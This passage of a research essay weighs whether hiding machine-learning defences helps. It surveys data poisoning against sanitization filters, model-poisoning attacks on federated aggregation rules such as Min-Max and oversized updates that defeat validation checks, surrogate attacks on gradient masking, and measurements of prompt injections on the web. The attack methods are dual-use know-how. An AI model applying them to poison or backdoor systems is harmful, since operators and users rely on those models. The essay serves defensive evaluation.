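Pavlovic admits that the result needs an attacker who takes every bait, and he calls the game a toy model. The result also mainly supports watching attackers. A company could apply it by leaving a decoy photo collection open to tampering and studying what people put there. Biggio and Roli similarly recommend honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable services that collect new spam and malware. The case for hiding the defence rests on symmetry, since if learning the attacker's type helps the defender, concealing the defender's type should hurt the attacker. That is plausible, but the game does not measure how much it hurts, and Pavlovic qualifies the conclusion with "if confirmed".

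Pavlovic's other idea concerns the effort of inventing an attack. He first considers why an owner can hide a key but not a program, when both are strings of bits. Encrypted data only has to be recoverable by someone with the key. An obfuscated program, one rewritten so that nobody can understand it, must still run and do its job, and cryptographers proved in 2001 that some programs cannot do so without giving away their code. Pavlovic therefore assumes that the attacker can read the system's code. What may remain hard is getting from that code to an attack. He defines the logical distance from a system S to an attack A as

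D(S, A) = the least running time among the shortest programs that turn the code of S into the code of A.

A system is logically secure if D(S, A) is large for every attack A. An attack might then run in a second and still take centuries to invent. Pavlovic imagines a system X built so that anyone who broke it could convert the attack into a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science that is still open. If the conversion takes time t, and the design of X does nothing to shorten it, then

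D(X, A) + t ≥ D(X, proof that P ≠ NP).

When t is small, finding the attack is almost as hard as finding the proof.

This argument shows that the existence of an attack does not mean someone will find it. But it offers little support for hiding a filter, because it assumes that the attacker has already read the design. A company also cannot use it to rate a real filter, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Outsiders have also broken a discouraging number of published defences. Most importantly, once somebody invents an attack, others can copy it.

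### First attacks and repeated attacks

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security policy in the White House, asked when secrecy still helps despite this kind of copying. He was puzzled that programmers say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships, since each group presumably understands its own problems. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but anyone who survives the pit or sees a companion fall walks around it next time and can tell others where it is. The value of hiding the pit thus depends on how often attackers come, how much they learn from each attempt, and how well they share it.

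Military conditions often favour secrecy because attacking a fort is expensive and dangerous, whereas computer attacks tend to take few resources. Swire reported that the American military's computers came under attack more than 10,000 times a month, and a trap that works ten times is unlikely to keep working against that many attacks. He expected secrecy to be weak for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption, which anyone can probe from home. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, summarises the rule that secrecy does little when probing takes few resources and more when probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless".

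Swire completed the model in a 2004 article. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the model weighs how much disclosure would help attackers against how much it would help defenders repair and improve their systems. Secrecy makes sense when disclosure would help attackers a lot and defenders little, as is typical of military secrets, while openness makes sense in the reverse case, which open-source programmers assume they are in. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) describes the project as a study of how far Kerckhoffs's assumption about ciphers extends to other systems.

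A spam filter meets none of Swire's three conditions for useful secrecy. Spammers can open an account with the mail provider, send themselves messages every day and see which ones arrive. They learn something about the rule from each result, and they can sell or post what they find. Suppose 100 spammers each send one test message a day, and each message has a 1% chance of revealing the rule. If they share their findings, the chance that the rule is still secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, after one day and 0.99⁷⁰⁰, less than 0.1%, after a week. If they don't share, each spammer still has a 93% chance of not knowing the rule after a week. Real figures are hard to get. In a comment on the security engineer Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that it is often difficult to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack.

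Suppose a company runs a filter once, on the photographs it has gathered to train a sign reader. The poisoner has one attempt and learns from it slowly, because they must wait until the company releases the model and then try out the yellow sticker. If the sticker has no effect, the poisoner cannot tell whether the filter caught the doctored photographs, the company never collected them, or the training was insensitive to them. There may be few other poisoners to tell, and by then the model is finished. On all three conditions, secrecy looks much more useful here than for spam.

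The filter also resembles surveillance, for which Swire makes an exception. Attackers discover a pit when one of them falls in, but a hidden camera can stay secret through many attacks. He recalls how British intelligence decoded a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States, then made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that Germany would not suspect that its code had been broken. A training filter that silently discards photographs is closer to the camera than to the pit, unlike a spam filter that visibly blocks a message.

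These advantages depend on the filter being unusual. On a mailing list, the security professional Dave Aitel objected to Swire's example of software that freezes when someone tampers with it, because an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary (Aitel, 2004, *Security & Obscurity*). Swire replied that this is not so when the program runs on someone else's machine and the attacker has only occasional access. Swire's reply holds for poisoning if the filter exists only inside the company. If the company downloaded a published filter, however, poisoners can download it too and test their own photographs until something gets through. By the time of the company's single training run, they may already have attacked the filter a thousand times. Swire (2004) calls the property that such a filter lacks "uniqueness".

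Frequent retraining weakens secrecy in a similar way. Biggio and Roli recommend it so that a classifier can keep up with new attacks, but each training run gives poisoners another chance to attack and another result to study.

Swire suggests that defenders can restore the conditions of a first attack by changing the defence. He proposed that vendors ship software in many slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy might fail on the next. The added protection has to outweigh the resources needed to make the change. Random changes work best, and changing a random key takes the fewest resources.

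Swire also found reason to think that knowledge spreads more slowly than in the model's worst case. In interviews in 2001, network security experts told him that many attackers followed scripts they did not understand and were stuck if, say, step 23 failed. Attackers can now often use a language model to find out what went wrong, so defenders should count less on this delay.

### Four ways to hide information from an attacker

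Biggio and Roli's survey gives four examples of security by obscurity in machine learning. The first, and the most relevant to poisoning, is to randomise when and where training data is collected. If the road-sign company draws its photographs from 10 of 40 possible collections, chosen at random, an attacker who has doctored only one collection has a 25% chance of reaching the model. The attacker can improve those odds by doctoring more collections, but this takes more work and makes the tampering more likely to be noticed.

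The defender can use a classifier that is difficult to reverse-engineer, such as an ensemble of several models. Biggio and Roli caution elsewhere in the survey that a badly combined ensemble can be less secure than its parts. They also recount how Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who built a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013, were misled by its complexity. Their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, and they suspected that the relevant features were hidden behind a transformation that was hard to invert. But their strategy suited simpler, linear classifiers. In the same year, they joined Biggio, Roli and others in showing that an attacker could evade nonlinear classifiers too, just by following the gradient.

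Hiding how a model works is hardest on phones, because the attacker owns the device. The survey *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026) describes a tool that renames a model's components, conceals its parameters and inserts extra layers and shortcuts to confuse anyone inspecting it. Such tools usually slow the model only modestly, though they can take up memory or need special hardware. They have the same weakness Pavlovic identified in obfuscated programs. The disguised model must still compute the same predictions, so an attacker can watch it run and recover its structure and parameters from its internal computations.

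Denying attackers access to the classifier or its training data is simpler, and Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, think it works against some attacks. Keeping a model's parameters secret prevents white-box attacks, and limiting queries hampers attackers who learn from the model's answers. Attackers can still build a surrogate from similar data, which is often public, and use the real system only to deliver the attack. Fenaux and colleagues see some use for secrecy even against these attackers, because they did better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended.

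Finally, the defender can add randomness to the classifier's answers to give attackers who probe it unreliable feedback. Biggio and Roli trace the idea to 2008 but consider it an open question how much randomness hinders an attacker training a surrogate. If the noise is independent each time and the attacker can repeat a query, averaging removes much of it, with 100 repetitions cutting the typical error to a tenth. The defender therefore also needs to limit queries. Randomness gives no direct protection against an attacker who poisons the training data before there is a model to query, although it may slow one who studies an earlier model to prepare for the next.

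### Gradient masking and surrogate models

Biggio and Roli cite, as a warning about hiding, defences that used gradient masking, a technique that conceals the gradient. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" only for defences whose design causes this masking, not for models that learn it in training.

A small example shows why a surrogate gets round it. Suppose a classifier gives an input x the score

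f(x) = 1 if w·x > b, and 0 otherwise.

The score is flat on both sides of the boundary, so its gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to move in. But the boundary is still there. The attacker asks the classifier to label a few hundred inputs and trains a smooth surrogate on the answers,

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v·x − c)).

The surrogate's gradient is g(x)(1 − g(x))v, which is never zero as long as v isn't, and it points across the surrogate's boundary. If the surrogate has learned roughly the right boundary, a step along the gradient, or against it for an input on the other side, also moves the input towards the real boundary. The attacker repeats this until the real classifier's output changes. Defensive distillation trains a network on the outputs of an earlier one, which flattens the new network's gradients. A surrogate attack of this kind broke it, and a stronger direct attack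 later did too.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) tested defences with search methods that need no gradient and found that many provided no real robustness. The paper calls this failure "obscurity" because the defences, though not secret, hid harmful inputs from particular search algorithms.

Gradient masking is a poor comparison for a secret poisoning filter. An attacker can defeat masking with a surrogate model because the classifier's outputs reveal its decision boundary, which is all the attacker needs. A trained sign reader's outputs reveal what it learned, but only indirectly which photographs the company removed before training. To learn about the filter, a poisoner would have to plant several kinds of doctored photograph, wait for the model to be trained, and see which kinds had affected it. This is possible, but each round of tests requires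 at least one training run, and the company may notice the tampering before the attacker gets a result.

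## The view that defences should be tested against the attackers who exist

Some researchers think that testing against an all-knowing attacker can misdirect effort. A company that spends its security budget on the cleverest imaginable attack may stay open to the crude ones that people use every day. These researchers want different priorities, but they do not recommend hiding a defence. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), who worked at universities and at companies including Meta and Norton, made this case at length in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The title refers to the gradient-following attacks common in research.

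### How attackers treat deployed systems

Apruzzese and colleagues asked a security company whether it encountered adversarial examples in practice. The company's phishing detector used several image classifiers to recognise web pages imitating well-known brands, and sent pages it could not classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022, the analysts received 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through about half of these, until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. The phishers had restyled the brand's name on 25 of the 100, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Others had left out the name or logo. Phishers have used such tricks against text-reading software for decades, and can do so without computing gradients.

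The sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so analysts would not have seen any page that an attacker had optimised well enough to earn a confident "harmless" score. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not prove how attackers had made a given page, and they end by conceding that real attackers may compute gradients.

A deployed classifier is also only one of several defences. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers. The first three look for automated behaviour, check whether the account obtained its permissions legitimately, and look for activity unlike an ordinary user's, such as posting very fast. In the fourth, classifiers examine the content. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the check for automation stops attackers who send many trial posts in a short time. Most research on evading spam filters assumes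 a single classifier whose decisions the attacker can see immediately.

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, entrants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they used, which ranged from 320 to 9,982. The winners were two specialists who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The third-placed entrant worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12, while the fourth-placed team probably automated most of its work. Ranking the teams by hours of human labour might have nearly reversed the order.

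*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) gives similar evidence from Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better.

### Threat models with costs in them

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% experimented on images, only 20% used real machine-learning systems, and 27% never mentioned economics. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most attack research concerns test-time evasion, whereas practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft.

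Apruzzese and colleagues want a threat model to specify what the attacker knows about, and can do to, every component of a system. For the road-sign company, that would mean explaining how 100 doctored photographs enter the public collection and survive any cropping, resizing and removal of duplicates before training. They also want threat models to include costs on both sides. Suppose a countermeasure costs K and lowers the yearly chance of an attack from q to q′, and the attack would do damage H. The countermeasure pays for itself if

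(q − q′)H > K.

Suppose a backdoor attack would cost the company $2 million. If a $50,000 check for pasted-square triggers lowers the annual chance of that attack from 10% to 2%, it reduces expected losses by $160,000 a year. If an equally expensive defence against mathematically optimised triggers lowers the annual chance of an attack using them from 1% to 0.2%, it reduces expected losses by $16,000 a year, so the company should buy only the first.

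Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar argument in an online exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. He asked why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples when many common attacks already got past detectors. He added that optimising the examples was not the hard part for a criminal, who also has to build a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious signature.

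Apruzzese and colleagues do not argue for obscurity, and they disagree less with the people who apply Kerckhoffs's principle than their paper's title suggests. A reviewer of the paper accepted defences built for attackers who can only send queries, but called it unreasonable to rely on a defence that works only because the attacker does not know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues called this observation legitimate and agreed that defences would ideally hold against fully informed attackers. They objected to rejecting a paper merely because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge, when real attackers are likely to lack it too.

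### Knowledge and capability

The phrase "worst-case attacker" combines assumptions about what the attacker knows and what the attacker can do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) separate these in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Knowledge covers what the attacker can observe, such as the training data or the model's parameters, and capability covers what the attacker can alter, such as the images or labels used in training.

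Capability determines A, the set of attacks available, and knowledge determines how well the attacker chooses from it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the tester should assume that the attacker finds the worst attack in A, but the principle does not specify how large A should be. Enlarging A can raise W(d), the worst-case damage, but never lower it, so a tester who overstates the attacker's capability may reject a defence that would have been good enough. A tester can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still assume that the attacker's capability is limited. For example, the attacker might have read every line of the company's filter but be able to alter only 10 of the company's 10,000 photographs.

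*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) applied this combination to federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones, train one model. Each phone trains on its own data and sends a server only an update, the change it would make to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them. A data poisoner tampers with the data on some phones. A model poisoner breaks into the phones and can send any update at all.

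Earlier work on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy typically assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of devices. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a cheap device costs about $25, so buying that many would cost over $6 billion. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which is harder because the attacker has to break into each phone and avoid detection. For Gboard, those shares are still a million and 100,000 phones.

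Small shares matter because the server uses only a few devices in each round of training. If it picks n devices at random and the attacker controls a share M, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised device is

1 − (1 − M)ⁿ.

With n = 25, this is 99.9% when M is 25%, but only 0.25% when M is 0.01%.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested simple defences, including norm-bounding. If an update u is longer than a threshold τ, the server shrinks it to length τ by multiplying it by τ/‖u‖. On three datasets, with realistic shares of compromised devices, no attack lowered the accuracy of a model protected by norm-bounding by more than about one percentage point. Two rules that need more computation were not meaningfully better. The attacker knew which rule the server used, and the model poisoner also knew τ, an assumption the paper attributes to "Kirchoff's law". The attacks included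 stronger ones that Shejwalkar and colleagues had adapted to each rule. The defences therefore worked by limiting what the attacker could do, without relying on secrecy.

They also call plain averaging, with no defence, highly robust, which is harder to accept. Model poisoning with 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on the CIFAR-10 photographs and from 85.4% to 76.4% on a set of shopping records. These figures also favour the defender, because they use the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. To keep that accuracy, an operator would have to notice later damage and go back to the better version.

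The results of Shejwalkar and colleagues also leave out backdoors, which need not lower a model's overall accuracy. The researchers note that simple label-flipping can plant a backdoor in federated learning despite the best defences of the time. Realistic limits on attackers' capability may therefore protect a model's general accuracy without protecting it from a hidden trigger.

For ordinary training, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access. Only 6.6% said their training data was publicly accessible, and 71.6% said outsiders had no access. But 13 of the 16 poisoning papers they considered assumed the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed a larger share. For the road-sign company, that range would be 1,000 to 3,000 photographs.

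Training data that an attacker cannot access may still come from public sources. Among respondents whose training data was inaccessible, about half used no public data, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned models made by others, so an attacker could reach them by publishing a backdoored model. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six of the attacks they studied are possible in practice, though often under conditions less favourable to the attacker than researchers assume. The answers were self-reported, so they omit any routes of attack that respondents did not know about.

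### Evidence on what real attackers know

There is little direct evidence about poisoners. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier survey of practitioners, recorded two cases and gave details of one. Workers who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. They did not need gradients, but they could change labels directly and were well placed to learn how the labels were checked. They therefore resembled Kerckhoffs's informed enemy more than an outsider guessing at a filter.

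There is more evidence about prompt injection, because attackers often leave injections on public web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and confirmed about 15,300 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and 99% were direct instructions to the model to abandon its task. The most common template was an instruction to produce random numbers instead. Many injections came from site owners who wanted to keep bots away, so not everyone who wrote one was an attacker in the usual sense. When Khodayari and colleagues tried injections on 13 models, the models followed them at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when they preserved the page's structure.

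Google's threat intelligence teams reached a similar view in *AI Threats in the Wild* (2026). They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files, but no significant use of the more advanced data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Attackers who had not adopted these prompts were presumably not tailoring new attacks to particular defences either.

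### Why the record may mislead

People who favour worst-case tests reply that observed attacks are a biased sample. Both web studies began by searching for known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues compiled 3,963 of them from published attacks and variations on those attacks, so their count would miss an injection worded to avoid familiar phrases. The 99% figure therefore partly reflects how they searched. Backdoors are probably even more under-recorded, because victims may never notice them.

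Incident reports do not yet provide enough evidence about real attackers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that research on attacks against AI systems is extensive but that few operational incidents have been documented. It still recommends acting early because the harm could be large. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a common format for reporting such incidents and describes emerging legal duties to report them, including those in the EU's AI Act.

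Attackers also improve when a target becomes worth the effort. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in the previous November, and expects them to become more sophisticated as AI systems can do more and attackers automate their work. The value of q in the cost calculation can therefore change, including in response to the defender's own choices. Once the road-sign company blocks pasted squares, an attacker who still wants the backdoor has a reason to try an optimised trigger, and the 1% chance assigned to that attack is out of date.

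A gradient-based test is useful even if attackers don't use gradients, because it lets a tester find out quickly whether a weakness exists. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This attacker can exploit the same weakness, but more slowly.

It is risky to conclude that an attack needs no defence because nobody has seen it used. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) comes close to doing so for systems that detect network intrusions. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of evidence that real intruders use gradients, and argues that most defences against such attacks require substantial resources and bring little benefit. That may be right where outsiders cannot query the detector and can change little of the traffic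 it inspects. But these limits on what intruders can do would justify the conclusion even if intruders knew exactly how the detector worked.

Limits on capability can also fail. The low shares in Shejwalkar and colleagues' work hold only if the operator can keep out large numbers of fake devices, and Grosse and colleagues warn against security assessments that depend on a query limit, since a company can easily change one. But a defender can at least check and enforce such limits, while it has no comparable way to limit what an attacker has read. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping the amount of data each device contributes was itself an effective defence against the data poisoning they studied.

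## How much a poisoner gains by knowing the defence

Suppose the road-sign company turns each photograph into a list of numbers and, before training, drops any photograph further than r = 10 from the average of its class. An attacker has supplied 3% of the photographs labelled "stop" and wants to move that class's average as far as possible, because a classifier that compares new signs with class averages will then misread some of them. Let μ be the mean of the clean photographs. If the attacker places all the poison at distance s from μ, in the direction of a unit vector u, and the filter accepts it, the mean becomes

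0.97μ + 0.03(μ + su) = μ + 0.03su.

The mean therefore moves by 0.03s if s is at most 10. If s is larger, the filter removes the poison and the mean does not move. The value of secrecy is the informed attacker's damage minus the uninformed attacker's.

| Attacker | Distance of the poison | Shift in the mean | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that r = 10 | 10 | 0.3 | none |
| Guesses that r = 5 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
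| Guesses that r = 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.3 |

Guessing too high a radius is worse for the attacker than guessing too low, because the damage grows steadily with the poison's distance up to the radius and then drops to zero. An attacker who thinks radii of 5, 10 and 30 are equally likely gets the best average result by putting all the poison at distance 30, but this company's filter would remove all of it. If the attacker instead put a third of the poison at each distance, the filter would remove only the third at distance 30, and the rest would move the mean by about 0.15.

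Attackers rarely have to guess, though. Companies often set such a radius by a rule, such as discarding the outermost 5% of each class. An attacker who photographs similar signs can measure the distance that contains 95% of them. If their estimate is 9.5, they move the mean by 0.285, so hiding the radius reduces the shift by only 0.015. The filter may also accept poison slightly more than 10 from the clean mean. If the company calculates the mean with the poison included, the mean moves towards the poison, and poison at a distance s from the clean mean passes as long as 0.97s ≤ 10. The attacker can then go out to 10.3 and move the mean by 0.31.

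### Passing several filters at once

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five filters of this general kind. Each discarded the most unusual 5% of each class before the defender trained a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The filters differed in what they counted as unusual:

- The distance filter drops points far from their class mean, as in the example above.
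- The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class means.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and drops the points that it fits badly.
- The subspace filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and drops points that stick out from them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter drops points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

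The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. None of the older poisoning attacks Koh and colleagues tried could evade the filters, since most of their inventors had not considered defences, so a static test using only those attacks would have made the filters look sound.

The new attacks got past the last three filters mainly by bunching the poisoned points together. A poisoned point with several copies beside it does not look isolated, however far it lies from the honest data. A tight bunch also pulls the main directions of variation towards itself and makes the model more likely to fit it. Koh and colleagues proved that bunching need not limit what the attacker can achieve. For two common types of linear classifier, if the region that the filter accepts is convex for each class, copies of only two poisoned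 points, one in each class, can produce any model that many different poisoned points can.

The distance and slab filters are harder to distort, because 3% of the data barely moves the class means. Here the attacker takes the optimisation problem that Biggio and Roli used to describe poisoning and adds the condition that every poisoned point must lie in F, the set of points that the filters accept.

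One of the attacks solves this by repeatedly moving each poisoned point a small step in the direction that most increases the trained model's errors, then returning any point that has left F to the nearest place inside it. In the road-sign example, F is a ball of radius 10, and the poisoned points end up on its surface.

The e-mail classifier used word counts, so the poisoned points had to be rounded to whole numbers. Rounding could push a point out of F or spread the bunched points apart. Koh and colleagues therefore limited the average distance a point would have after rounding, and used two or three copies of each rounded point.

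Two other attacks first choose a bad model that the defender might end up with, then look for poison that leads training towards it. An attacker who knows roughly what the final model will be can also pick points that this model fits well, to get past the loss filter. One of these attacks raised a spam classifier's error to 17% after 27 seconds of computation, whereas the step-by-step attack took 286 minutes.

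With 3% poison, the strongest attack raised the error on Enron e-mails from 3% to 24%, and on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%. It raised the error less on pictures of dogs and fish, from 1% to 8%, and hardly changed the error in telling handwritten 1s from 7s. An earlier proof had established that a poisoner can do little damage on the digits when the distance and slab filters are used together, so the company could publish its filters for that task and lose almost nothing.

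### What uncertainty about the filter costs the attacker

To reach the 24% figure, an attacker needs a list of the five candidate filters but does not need to know which one the company uses. Koh and colleagues designed each attack to pass all five, ran the filters one at a time, and judged the attack by its worst result.

Preparing for all five defences only slightly reduced the damage an attacker could do. Allowing for the slab filter lowered the error the attacker could cause by a few percentage points, for example from 8% to 5% on the dogs and fish with 1% poison. Allowing for the subspace and nearest-neighbour filters had no noticeable effect. A company that used the distance filter would therefore gain only a few points by concealing which of the other four defences it had added. A company without the distance filter could gain much more by concealing its absence, because an attacker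 who knew could place poison arbitrarily far away. However, its safety would then depend on attackers wrongly believing that it used the filter.

A poisoner loses more by overlooking a filter altogether. Koh and colleagues improved an older attack to handle word counts, but it still took no account of the loss filter. When the company used that filter, the attack produced 10.0% error on the e-mails, while an attack designed to pass the filter produced 23.7%. Not all of the 14-point difference can be credited to secrecy, because the second attack also aims for a chosen bad model, which can strengthen it in ways unrelated to the filter.

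Koh and colleagues also tested attackers who were wrong about the training procedure. In one test, the company used the distance filter and a tenth of the regularisation strength the attacker had assumed (regularisation is a penalty that discourages large parameters). The step-by-step attack then caused less than 10% error on the e-mails, but the strongest attack still caused 22%. The attacks also kept working against four of the five filters when the company used a different loss function or trained by a quick approximate method. The loss filter prevented much of the damage in these cases because it uses a trained model to decide which points to drop, so an attacker who mispredicts the model also mispredicts which points will pass. Koh and colleagues advise attackers to leave a margin for error, which means guessing a radius somewhat below 10.

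These experiments varied the learning method while the filters' cut-offs stayed fixed. They do not measure how much a poisoner loses by guessing r wrongly. The best direct comparisons between right and wrong guesses about a defence come from federated learning.

### Guessing the aggregation rule

The server's main defence there is often its aggregation rule, the method it uses to combine the devices' updates. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) varied only whether the attacker knew the rule, keeping the data, the model and the number of compromised devices the same. They did this for three rules. Krum uses only the update that lies closest to its neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The median takes the middle value of each parameter.

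The attacker controlled 20 of 100 devices and saw only the data on those 20. In each round, the attacker estimated which way every parameter was about to move and tried to push each one the other way. Against Krum, the compromised devices sent almost identical bad updates, so each had close neighbours and looked central. The attacker searched for the largest change that Krum would still select.

The devices attacked the trimmed mean by sending values just above the highest honest values or just below the lowest. If the server trims 20 values from each end, it removes the 20 poisoned values from one end but 20 honest ones from the other, so the average of the rest shifts towards the poisoned values. Fang and colleagues used the same attack against the median. The table gives error rates for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

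| Server's rule | No attack | Attack designed for Krum | Attack designed for the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 70% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 15% | 25% |
| Median | 13% | 18% | 20% |

An attacker who picks the wrong one of these two attacks loses 56 points against Krum, 10 against the trimmed mean and 2 against the median. It would be a mistake to conclude that hiding Krum is worth 56 points, because an attacker who is unsure of the rule has good reason to bet on Krum. Suppose they give Krum probability p and split the rest evenly between the other two rules. The attack designed for Krum then has an expected error of

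0.70p + 0.165(1 − p),

and the other attack has an expected error of

0.14p + 0.225(1 − p).

The first is larger whenever p exceeds about 10%. Unless the attacker thinks Krum very unlikely, they will use the right attack against it without knowing which rule is in use, so hiding Krum gains nothing. Secrecy then helps only the trimmed mean, by 10 points, and the median, by 2. A company that chose its rule to limit the damage an informed attacker could do would avoid Krum anyway. With the median, it would face 20% error and gain almost nothing by hiding the rule.

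### Attacks that need no knowledge of the rule

An attacker need not bet on one rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, designed attacks that exploit what the rules have in common, which is that they distrust updates far from the others. The attacker sends

m = b + γp,

where b is an average of honest updates, which the attacker can estimate with the compromised devices' own data, p is a harmful direction and γ sets how far to go. An attacker who knows the rule tunes γ to do as much harm as that rule permits. One who does not know it can use the Min-Max attack, which raises γ until m is as far from some honest update as the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The Min-Sum attack applies a stricter limit to the sum of squared distances.

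Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried both kinds of attack on seven rules. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost on the CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker controlled 20% of devices and could not see the honest devices' updates. The last column compares the most damaging of the three attacks with Min-Max. An attacker who does not know the rule must choose one attack in advance, and Min-Max does more damage than Min-Sum on average across the seven rules (31.9 points against 29.3).

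| Server's rule | Accuracy with no attack | Lost to tailored attack | Lost to Min-Max | Lost to Min-Sum | Gain from knowing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 | 29.4 |
| Multi-Krum (averages several of Krum's choices) | 67.6% | 35.3 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 3.6 |
| Bulyan (Krum's choices, then a trimmed mean) | 66.9% | 34.6 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.0 | 38.7 | 27.9 | 6.3 |
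| Median | 65.5% | 39.1 | 34.1 | 39.5 | 5.4 |
| Adaptive federated averaging (drops updates that point in unusual directions) | 66.8% | 46.8 | 22.2 | 16.0 | 24.6 |
| Trimmed mean with an extra rejection step | 66.8% | 56.0 | 42.1 | 19.9 | 13.9 |

Knowing the defence gains the attacker 12 points on average, but the gain varies widely between rules. For four of the seven rules it is about 6 points or less, and part of that may be chance, because each result is an average of only three training runs. In one case, an attacker who could not see the honest updates did 3.9 points more damage than one who could. For Krum and adaptive federated averaging, the gain is too large to dismiss as chance.

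The gain from knowing the defence also depends on the data, so a company could not use this table alone to work out what secrecy is worth for its own rule. Adaptive federated averaging has a gap of about 25 points on the photographs, but a gap of only 1.3 points on handwritten characters from thousands of people, where the tailored attack lowered its accuracy by 75.3 points and Min-Max lowered it by 74.0. Krum's large gap disappears on a set of shopping records, where both attacks reduced the model to random guessing.

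Tailored attacks were not always the strongest. On the handwritten characters, the attack designed for multi-Krum reduced accuracy by 57.1 points, while the untailored Min-Max attack reduced it by 79.5. Knowing the defence did not put an attacker at a disadvantage, because an informed attacker could also have used Min-Max. But a designer who tested only against the tailored attack would have underestimated the possible loss of accuracy by more than 20 points.

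The last rule in the table includes an extra step proposed by Fang and colleagues, in which the server checks how each update affects a small validation set and rejects the most harmful ones. In their own tests, one version of this step reduced the error under the attack designed for the trimmed mean from 23% to 12%, the same as with no attack. The attack designed for Krum, nominally the wrong one for this defence, still raised the error to 18%. Neither attack took the rejection step into account.

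Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defeated the check by making the malicious updates enormous. The underlying rule, such as trimmed mean, already ignores updates that large, so leaving any one of them out hardly changes the result, and the check gives malicious and honest updates almost the same score. The server then rejects some of each and keeps malicious updates large enough to wreck the model. On the shopping records, this attack lowered accuracy by 89.2 points from 91.9%, while Min-Max, which does not use knowledge of the defence, lowered it by 8.5. Keeping the defence secret therefore prevented a loss of about 81 points, far more than for any other rule on the same data, because the defence was useless once the attacker understood it.

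Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a stronger rule, which finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes those furthest along it. The most damaging attack on this rule was one they had designed against it, which lowered accuracy on the photographs by 6.1 points. Hiding the rule from that attacker could therefore save at most 6.1 points.

Together, the two papers show how quickly the value of secrecy can change. On the photographs, the 2019 attacks did between 6.1 and 19.8 points of damage even when the attacker knew the rule. The 2021 Min-Max attack did more damage than that to six of the seven rules without knowing which it faced. Attackers had found a better general method in the meantime, without any leak. A company that relied on a safety margin measured against the 2019 attacks would have lost it.

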